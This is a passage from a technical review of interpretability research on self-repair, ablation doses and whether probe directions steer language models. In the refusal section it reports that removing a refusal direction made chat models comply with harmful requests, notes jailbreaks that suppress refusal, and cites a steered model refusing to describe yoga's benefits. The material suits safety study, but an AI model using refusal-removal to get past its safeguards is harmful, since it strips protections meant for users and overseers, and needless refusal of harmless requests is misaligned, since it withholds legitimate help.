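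Even heads in the last layer of Pythia models showed self-repair. In this design, the last attention layer and the last MLP run in parallel, so no component comes after them. The compensation comes from the scale factor $S$, which is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number $S'$. The logit then changes by

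$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head leaves 9.5, and rescaling raises this to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the loss without any response from a later component. However, rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can enlarge the correct token's lead but cannot restore a lead that the ablation has reversed.

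Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. To get a usable average, they kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and clipped the percentages to between 0 and 100. They treat the result as a sign that rescaling matters rather than as a precise measurement. In one place they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the earlier example, the head had a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair was 0.3, so 30% of the direct effect would be 0.15, or half of the self-repair.

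Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the self-repair to individual MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head. If the head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. They call this anti-erasure.

A few neurons can have a large effect on self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B, the most compensating of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. This exaggerates the role of those few neurons, because the researchers picked the top neuron separately for each token and many others changed slightly in directions that cancelled out. They did not report how much of self-repair this mechanism explains overall. The responsible neurons also varied between prompts.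 For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The researchers concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components, which they call counterweights, respond to a signal by opposing it. Ablating the signal ends this opposition rather than switching anything on. Earlier studies could not test this properly because they compared only the signal's presence with its removal. A component that switches on at some threshold and one that responds gradually can look the same in that comparison.

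They therefore varied the signal in steps. They gave four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of statements that differed in one fact and asked whether each statement was true or false. In every model, they identified one or two "core" neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then set the core to different values between its activation $a$ on the statement and its activation $a'$ on the partner statement, or beyond:

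$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

At a dose $\lambda$ of 1, the neuron keeps its normal value. At −1 it takes the value it has for the opposite verdict, and at 0 it takes the value halfway between those two. For example, if a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then doses of 1, 0 and −1 on the true statement set it to 6, 4 and 2.

In standard ablations, the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Setting this neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which goes well past the value for the false statement. Mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average, can also overshoot when the two activations in a pair are close. If they are 5.2 and 4.8 and the average over all prompts is 4, replacing the first with the average is a dose of −5. In the study's data, mean ablation reached doses of magnitude 5.1. Some of the noise in self-repair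 could therefore come from ablations disturbing the signal by very different amounts on different prompts.

At each dose, the team measured how much a later direction contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by replacing the direction's activation with the one it had on the partner statement, whose core they had shifted by the mirror-image dose. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

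$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$, so its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, while a relay has a positive slope, so its contribution falls. One counterweight neuron in Mistral-7B has an intercept of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It opposes the correct verdict by about 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 halfway to full reversal of the core, and has almost no effect at full reversal. An experimenter who compared only the intact and fully reversed states would see its contribution rise by 0.8 and might mistake it for a backup.

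Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) followed the law by the study's criterion. The slope tended to be steeper where the weights of the core and the later direction were more closely aligned. This suggests that the connection exists before any ablation, although the same alignment predicted a direction's effect in the intact model about equally well.

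Ahmad and colleagues then returned to the names task in GPT-2 Small. They swapped the names to vary the signal in two of the name movers, and examined the published circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next. Five of the other six were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Two more backup heads showed no measurable response. The tenth head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight once the team also controlled head 10.7.

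### How far the new account goes

On average, the contributions changed gradually over the whole range, which is good evidence against a simple picture in which a component stays at its resting level until the signal falls below a threshold and then takes over. The team fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at doses of one half and minus one half, where the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A slightly curved line fitted these points better, so the response is not exactly straight. The tests also used averages over hundreds of prompts, and a component's average would rise gradually even if it switched on abruptly at a different dose on each prompt.

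The count of 68 is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems, because a direction in the four larger models qualified if its slope differed reliably from zero, even if the line fitted poorly. For the GPT-2 heads, the team also required any curvature to be small compared with the slope.

A negative slope does not show that a component was opposing the signal beforehand either. A head could contribute nothing in the intact model, 0.1 at the halfway point and 0.2 when the signal is reversed. It would fit the law perfectly, with a slope of −0.1, and most people would call it a backup. Some of the 52 counterweights supported the correct verdict even in the intact model. One direction in Mistral-7B has an intercept of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it contributed about 0.22 in the intact model and more as the core's signal weakened. The paper says that its results do not rule out components that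 become active only after an ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues' figure for normalisation and Rushing and Nanda's higher one can both be right, because they measure different quantities under different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues report that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the change in a counterweight's own contribution, the largest share found for three prominent counterweights, each in a different model. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping in the activation for the opposite verdict need not, and Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not carry over to deletions.

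The main experiment covers only true-or-false verdicts at a single token, and the team chose the later directions because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence of how common each kind is in a whole model. The law also holds only within the range of natural activations, and most responses levelled off at doses beyond −1.

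The studies support a combination of two explanations for self-repair. A large part of it, especially on the names task in small models, occurs because later layers that already oppose a signal do so less when it is weakened. Rescaling adds to the repair when researchers delete components. The backup heads respond more gradually than their name suggests, but nobody has shown that all of them opposed the signal in the intact model.

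### Weak under removal, but under steering?

Self-repair can make a real cause look unimportant. The name movers write the correct name to the output in the intact model, but a researcher who judged them only by removing them would see a drop of 5%. A feature chosen by correlation could fail a removal test for the same reason. Measuring the direct effect avoids this problem for components that write straight to the output, but a developer who wants to switch a behaviour off needs to know the total effect.

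Partial repair does not usually hide the most important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after a large reduction. If later layers restore 70% of the loss from removing a head with a direct effect of 2, the remaining effect of 0.6 is much larger than the 0.1 from a minor head with no repair. Errors are more likely for borderline components, or when the amount of repair differs greatly between components.

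Whether self-repair also weakens steering depends on which explanation is right. Suppose the neuron that subtracts 0.7 for every 1 an earlier head adds keeps that ratio at all strengths. Doubling the head's output from 1 to 2 then raises the logit by 0.3 instead of 1, so the neuron weakens the effect of amplification as much as that of removal. A backup that becomes active only when the signal is missing would weaken the effect of removal but not of amplification.

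There are hints that later components also resist added signals. Rushing and Nanda added multiples of a GPT-2 Medium head's output to the residual stream that the head reads. The head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount they added. Other heads strengthened their effect instead.

Ahmad and colleagues found that pushing the core further towards the opposite verdict had diminishing returns in two of the three models with detailed results. On true statements in Gemma-2-9B, the first full step lowered the margin for the correct answer by 2.85, but the fourth lowered it by only 0.54. Counterweights may have caused some of this, but the residual stream vector also grew longer, which reduced the influence of everything written to it. The team did not test doses above 1, which would amplify a signal already present.

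A steering effect could also be weak because later layers hardly respond to the chosen direction. To distinguish this from self-repair, an experimenter could steer the model while holding the compensating components at their original values, and check whether the behaviour changes more. Gupta and colleagues did this for ablations by freezing selected heads that had responded to the damage, and found that those responses protected the prediction at every model size. None of these studies did the same for steering.

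## Experiments that test one direction for both jobs

To test whether a direction that detects a concept also controls it, researchers steer the model along that direction. In 2023 and 2024, this worked well enough in studies of refusal and truthfulness to suggest that directions that detect a concept would reliably control it. More recent studies have found directions that detect a concept almost perfectly but do little to control it. A direction can also control a concept without detecting it, by changing the output through a part of the network that the model does not normally use.

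### Refusal and truth

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared mean activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the difference between the two means from the activations at every layer and token made the models answer requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

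To find this direction, the team computed a difference in means at every layer and at each token after the request, then kept the candidate that worked best when they intervened on a separate set of requests. The study therefore shows that one of these candidates controls refusal, not that every direction separating harmful from harmless requests would. Control also depended on the system prompt. With the direction removed from its weights, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful test requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% when it had its default one.

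Chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests and few harmless ones, so comparing the two mixes harmfulness with refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two concepts in 2025, according to *Minionese* (2026). They found a harmfulness direction in the request and a refusal direction in the tokens after it, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model cannot do. The directions differed, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

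Work on truthfulness relied more on detection. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on every attention head of LLaMA-7B to tell true from false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and pushed each head's output along a truth direction while the model generated answers. They tuned the strength of the push separately for each direction. The scores below combine truthfulness and informativeness.

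| Direction added | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 |
| Difference in means | 42.3 |

Choosing heads by probe accuracy worked well enough here, but the direction used within those heads mattered a lot. Using the difference in means raised the score by 11.8 points, while using the probe weights raised it by 4.3, although both directions came from the same labelled answers. This would be expected if a probe's weights are a filter and the difference in means is a pattern.

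Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the two kinds of direction more directly. They showed LLaMA-2 models statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and had the models label them TRUE or FALSE. Then they added a truth direction to the activations for false statements or subtracted it for true ones. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as it labelled statements that really had the opposite truth value, and 0 means no change. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions learned from statements on other topics:

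| Training statements | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and countries | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| "x is larger than y" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| "x is larger than y" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 |

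The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not predict which ones would steer the model. Within one method, adding the "smaller" statements made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but weakened their effect on the model.

Part of the gap between the methods may come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own measure, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. If $\Delta$ is the difference in means and the regression direction lies at an angle $\varphi$ to it, the regression push has length $|\Delta|\cos\varphi$, while the difference-in-means push has length $|\Delta|$. At 60 degrees, the regression push would be half as long. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference in means had a much smaller advantage and sometimes did worse than regression.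 With directions learned from cities, its effects were 0.58 and 0.89, against 0.55 and 0.99 for regression.

### A format direction from the output vocabulary

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tests whether the direction that detects a behaviour also controls it, using two behaviours of Gemma 2-2B, a small chat model. In the first, the model always wrapped its answer in code fences made of backticks when it had to answer in JSON, a data format that begins with an opening brace.

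Adding a token's row of the final matrix to the residual stream raises that token's logit. The team subtracted the fence's row from the brace's row and scaled the result to length one. This direction distinguished runs that led to fences from runs that led to clean JSON. Adding 3.5 times this direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every answer to 32 arithmetic questions, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions or ten directions built from unrelated tokens had this effect.

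One direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrote a brace or a fence, but this was an easy test. The direction favours the brace over the fence by construction, and the team applied it in the layers that determine which one the model writes. It detects the token that the model is about to write. A direction found in the usual way, by taking the difference in means between fenced and clean runs, was almost perpendicular to it, so we can't infer that such a direction would also have worked.

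### Invented countries

The second behaviour is making up facts. When asked "What is the capital of Norlandia?", Gemma 2-2B often named a capital instead of responding that the country was unfamiliar. The team wrote 50 questions about invented entities and 50 matching ones about real entities, then tried several ways of detecting the difference and acting on it.

| Direction or unit | Detection | Effect of intervening |
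|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Perfect (AUROC of 1.000) | Fewer refusals, so more invented answers |
| One SAE feature | Active on 88% of invented and 0% of real entities | No change in refusals when amplified up to 50 times |
| Cautious minus confident opening words | Near-perfect (AUROC of about 1) | Invented answers fell from about 70% to about 40% |

A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 of 26 onwards, but setting the 500 most discriminating neurons of one layer to zero did not change the behaviour.

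The result in the third row of the table doesn't fully fit the paper's title. That row's direction is the average output row of words such as "Unfortunately" minus the average output row of words such as "The" and "Paris". It detected invented entities almost perfectly and prevented many invented answers, without causing any refusals on the real questions. Only the direction and the units that came from the activations clearly failed.

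Those failures may have occurred because the detectors respond to unfamiliar strings of letters. The invented names look made up, and the length of the name's input vector, before any layer had run, already separated the two groups with 83% accuracy. The team replies that one attention head also separates obscure real entities from famous ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. But obscure names are rarer in text, so familiarity with the name could explain both results. The paper describes the difference in means as capturing differences in the structure of the prompts. If so, steering along it failed because the contrast was confounded, and the experiment is weaker evidence that knowing about an entity and acting on that knowledge are separate.

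The team's explanation is that late layers mostly prepare to copy the entity's name, so the model predicts "Nor" with about 99% probability and the detection signal is too small to change that prediction. But this imbalance is even greater for real entities, so it doesn't explain why the model goes wrong on invented ones.

### The angle between detection and refusal

The paper's central measurement is the angle between the hand-picked detection direction and a refusal direction. The team built the refusal direction by subtracting the output rows of "The", "Yes", "is" and "It" from those of "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I". The cosine was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so the team regards 0.12 as a weak but real alignment. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and instruction tuning barely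 changed it for Gemma 2-2B.

The word lists alone could produce this number. The detection direction favours "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This" over "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The word "I" is on the favoured side of both directions, "The" is on the disfavoured side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all the rows were perpendicular and equally long, the overlap would give

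$$\cos = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11.$$

Real rows are not exactly perpendicular, but the team used the same lists for every model, so a similar cosine in each is unsurprising. The difference in means shares no words with the refusal direction, and the cosine between the two was −0.06.

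The team then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On a new set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented entities and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. These are useful gains, but the team did not show that the rotation caused them, because it did not test the unrotated direction on the same questions. A vector rotated by 15 degrees still has a cosine of 0.97 with the original. In the smaller trial that led the team to choose this angle, the model refused 60% of 20 invented entities without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, so the two directions differed by one question.

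The same trial shows that the angle reveals little about steering. At 90 degrees, where nothing of the detection direction remains, the model refused 80%, so two perpendicular directions had almost the same effect. The paper also concludes that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. For the format behaviour, which was easy to control, the cosine between a data-driven detector and the controlling direction was also close to zero. The two near-perfect detectors of invented entities had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction from which to measure an angle. Llama 3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every invented entity without any steering.

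The paper suggests checking whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it, instead of using the angle. The format direction detects its behaviour almost perfectly, while the refusal direction separates invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This may correctly describe how the two cases differ, but a researcher can apply the check only after finding a direction that controls the behaviour.

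### A concept the behaviour may not depend on

People take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss has been settled or is still on paper. Economists call this the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They computed a direction at layer 18 from the difference in mean activations between the open and settled versions of 756 prompt pairs. On other pairs, the settled version scored higher along this direction 75% to 93% of the time, depending on the set.

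They then steered along this direction while the model chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level of 1 to 5. At all five strengths, the median change in both answers was zero. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "settled" or "open". The average risk level fell steadily, from 0.09 above the unsteered average at the most "open" setting to 0.08 below it at the most "settled" one. Even if this effect is real, it is very small, and the study gives no confidence intervals.

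Walsh and Barkett argue that the push was not simply too weak, because even weak pushes in opposite directions should have had opposite effects. But if a push is weak enough, random variation can hide the direction of its effect. They tested only one layer and the last token, and they say the result applies to that configuration.

Steering may also have failed to change the model's bets because they do not depend on whether an outcome is settled, in which case even a perfect representation of that fact would not control them. The study first gave the wagering task to 25 models without steering, and their choices did not follow the human pattern. Within Gemma's matched prompts, pairs that differed more along the direction did not differ more in wager or risk, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.00. A further check asked the model to label each scenario as settled or open. Steering towards "settled"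 raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, so the direction had some influence on answers about the concept itself. However, this check was flawed because some prompts contained the instruction twice.

### Language, at the right layer

Choosing a direction by correlation has worked most clearly for the language a model writes in. *Steering the Language Axis* ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, on activations for translated sentence pairs. It kept the component that best separated the two languages, without using any intervention to choose it. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding this direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length.

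The effect appeared in seven models from four families, but it depended heavily on the layer and strength. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23, while English to Spanish worked in layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. In Qwen 3.5-9B, the study could achieve complete control in both directions, but across all the layers and strengths it tried, only 6.6% of outputs switched successfully from English to Chinese, compared with 82.5% from Chinese to English. A researcher who tested a single setting could easily have concluded that the model represents Chinese without using that representation. The null result for realized gains may also be due to the settings tested.

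A high share of Chinese characters was not enough for useful control either. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%, largely because some outputs contained no valid answer. With strong steering, the model always wrote in Chinese and gave no valid answers. Unlike in the truth experiments, the difference in means was not the better method here. With pushes of equal size, a direction based on average differences between paired examples switched English to Chinese in 11.2% of cases, while the principal component did so in 24.5%.

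### Control through a dormant path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) constructs a network in which a direction can control the output even though the network never uses it. For an input $x$, the three hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$. The first unit follows the input but does not affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. Patching either of these units alone leaves the output unchanged.

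We can patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden units differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the part of this difference along the direction is $(2, 2, 0)$. The patch therefore changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for input 5. This happens because the first unit correlates with the input and the second affects the output, even though the signal normally travels through the third.

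The team looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on the names task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it produces a desired output. In one MLP, patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly increased it. The MLP's output matrix ignores at least three quarters of these activations' dimensions. When the team removed the ignored part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction trained on the residual stream, an equivalent removal lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They call the MLP result an interpretability illusion because it seems to locate a feature where the model does not use one.

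Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that the search in the MLP failed to find anything, because the direction it produced changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a model often spreads a signal over several components, so a component that halves the model's preference for an answer matters even if it rarely reverses the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that useful directions commonly include a part that later weights map to zero, because nothing in training keeps activations out of those dimensions.

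To show that the test would also reject a good direction, they apply it to the third unit of the toy network. Removing the ignored part of $(0, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But this vector is less than half the length of the original. When Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, the output reaches 5, so the good direction passes. The dormant direction passes as well, because the toy output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network, but it is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

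Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. By this rule, if patching the whole MLP has an effect of −8% and patching one direction has an effect of 46.7%, patching the rest must have an effect of about −55%. Patching the direction alone has a larger effect because the rest no longer offsets it.

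A direction trained with an objective that rewards ever larger effects often has a larger effect than the network itself produces. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one such direction, trained just before the output, had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, and most of the excess disappeared.

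Someone who only wants to change a model's output may not mind using a dormant path, provided the change is reliable and the text stays coherent. But a trained direction that uses a dormant path is a poor guide to what the model normally does. For example, the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues trained had more influence than their probe's direction, but that does not show it was closer to the model's own representation of sentiment.

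### What the successful cases share

Where steering worked well, researchers used intervention results at some stage, even when the direction came from correlation. Arditi and colleagues used these results to choose among candidate directions, and Li and colleagues used them to set the strength. Marks and Tegmark first used patching to find the tokens and layers that affected the answer. The language study searched through layers and strengths. Such a search can still fail, as amplifying the SAE feature for invented entities had no effect on refusals at any strength.

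The successful cases also involve concepts close to what the model writes next, such as the language of the answer, its opening token, a refusal, or the word TRUE. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why later layers might use truth even outside a labelling task. In its one-layer setup, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so separating true from false helps the model predict the text that follows. By contrast, a model can represent that a name is unfamiliar without having learned to refuse, or that a loss is settled without having learned to bet less.

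This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known and rests on about half a dozen concepts. Each of the two main failures was found in a single small Gemma model, with only a few directions tested, and both involve concepts that may be confounded or irrelevant to the behaviour. Researchers also choose which concepts to study and are more likely to publish striking results, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often a direction that detects a concept well will also steer the model. A fairer estimate would need a list of concepts fixed in advance, some close to the output and some far from it, with the same search over layers and steering strengths for each.

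## How later layers decide what a direction can do

In the experiments on single directions, steering worked best for concepts close to the words the model was about to write. The layers after the intervention determine how a push along a direction affects those words, and researchers can measure this effect. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva split the effect of a small push into three factors. Capacity is how much the push changes the output overall, and responsiveness is how easily the concept's words can gain probability at that point in the text. Alignment is how far the push favours those words over others.

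### From a push to a probability

Shafran and Geva represent a concept by a list of tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the token is on the list and 0 otherwise. The probability of the concept is then $\sum_i r_i p_i$.

A small push $v$ changes the logits by about $\Delta z = Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{z_i}$. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, a token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average:

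$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big)$$

Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives the covariance between $r$ and $\Delta z$, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance equals the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$\sum_i r_i\,\Delta p_i \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

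This product is the attribution of the push on a single prompt, with the concept's probability as the output.

Suppose a model with a three-word vocabulary is completing "This movie is" and gives "great" a 20% probability, "terrible" 20% and "long" 60%. The concept is praise, and "great" is the only word on its list. A push raises the logit of "great" by 0.5 and lowers that of "terrible" by 0.5. The average logit change, weighted by probability, is $0.2\times 0.5 - 0.2\times 0.5 = 0$, so "great" gains about $0.2\times 0.5 = 0.10$, or 10 percentage points. Recomputing the softmax exactly gives 11.4 points.

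The capacity is $\sqrt{0.2\times 0.5^2 + 0.2\times 0.5^2} \approx 0.32$, the responsiveness is $\sqrt{0.2\times 0.8} = 0.40$, and the alignment is 0.79. Their product is 0.10. The table compares this push with others.

| Starting probability of "great" | Change in logits (great, terrible, long) | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in "great" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.79 | +10 points |
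| 20% | +0.05, −0.05, 0 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.79 | +1 point |
| 20% | −0.5, +0.5, 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.79 | −10 points |
| 20% | 0, −0.61, +0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% (with "long" at 79%) | +0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.29 | +0.6 points |

A push that raised all three logits by 0.5 would have a capacity of zero, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The three factors overlap because they all depend on the starting probabilities. The bottom row has the same logit changes as the top row and differs only in its starting probabilities, yet all three factors are lower. If the concept's words have a total probability of $P$, and the push raises their logits by $D$ more on average than those of the other words, the product of the factors simplifies to $P(1-P)D$. A given push therefore has the largest effect when $P$ is one half, and almost no effect when the concept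 is very unlikely or nearly certain.

### Few directions reach the output

Shafran and Geva measured the factors in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using 50 concepts such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. A language model completed 304 sentence openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once neutrally and once for each concept. Each concept's token list contains every token that appears in its training completions but never in the neutral ones. There were only 243 neutral training completions, so an unrelated word could get onto the list by appearing in just one completion about the concept.

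To study capacity, they used the matrix $G = J^\top F J$, where $F$ is the matrix of derivatives of the softmax. The capacity of $v$ is $\sqrt{v^\top G v}$, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$ show how the sensitivity of the output is distributed over directions. They then calculated an effective number of directions,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which is 25 if 25 directions matter equally and the rest don't matter at all. The median was between 23.3 for Qwen and 47.2 for Llama, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the dimensions of the residual stream. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and reached 37 to 97 in late ones.

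Shafran and Geva overstate their result when they conclude that only this small subspace affects the output, because the formula gives most weight to the largest eigenvalues. If one direction had a sensitivity of 10 and a thousand others had 0.01 each, the effective number would be 4, even though the thousand weak directions would account for half of the total sensitivity.

Directions chosen by correlation have more capacity than random ones, but not by much. The difference in means had 90% more, and the weights of a probe had 38% more. If all of the sensitivity were spread evenly over 25 of 3,600 dimensions, a direction inside that subspace would have $\sqrt{3600/25} = 12$ times the capacity of a random one. No fixed direction could reach that capacity in every context, because the sensitive subspace changes, but a typical concept direction still appears to lie mostly outside it.

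### Words that can gain probability

Raising a token's probability from 5% to 10% requires increasing its logit by about 0.75 relative to the others, while raising it from 0.01% to 10% requires an increase of about 7. An intervention strong enough to produce the larger increase would usually disturb much else.

Shafran and Geva tested this by steering with increasing strength while a language model judged the fluency of the text. As long as average fluency stayed above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 94.5% of the probability gained went to tokens that were already among the top 2.5% before steering. Random directions produced the same pattern, so it seems to come mainly from the context. However, Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the top 2.5% includes about 6,400, and those normally hold nearly all of the probability before steering. The result rules out promoting words that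 make no sense in the context, but steering could still promote most words that do make sense there.

Low responsiveness may also be part of why attempts to make Gemma 2-2B refuse questions about invented countries failed. The model was nearly certain to copy the country's name, which left almost no probability for words that could begin a refusal.

### The best direction depends on the context

To study alignment, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would promote a concept most efficiently at each of several points in eight neutral texts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers, their cosine similarity was still below 0.2 in most of the models. When Shafran and Geva used the best direction from one context in another, it had less than a tenth of the alignment of that context's own best direction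 in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

The word lists probably cause part of this variation, because different words on a list are plausible in different sentences. "Promoting geographic locations" could mean raising "France" in one context and "river" in another. The test also used directions optimised for a single context, and a direction averaged over many contexts may keep more of what those contexts share. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) describes the Jacobian Lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues built on this idea. The lens averages the Jacobian over many prompts to give each vocabulary token one vector per layer, which researchers can use for steering.

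Alignment also varies between positions in the same prompt. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and steered it along a difference-in-means direction for green, one position at a time. The last position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The first-order effect on the probability of answering "green" was 3.2 times as large at that word as at the last position. Responsiveness was the same for both, because the answer always comes at the end. The capacity at "green" must therefore have been about half that of the last position. Many researchers steer only at the last token, and here they would have missed the position with the larger effect.

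### What happens when one factor is low

Shafran and Geva next took 16,000 passages of web text and steered at one of the last eight positions, using the difference in means for each concept. They compared cases in the top quarter for a factor with cases in the bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the concept's probability rose 84% less when only capacity was low and 95% less when only responsiveness was low. When only alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely, and when all three were low, steering had no effect.

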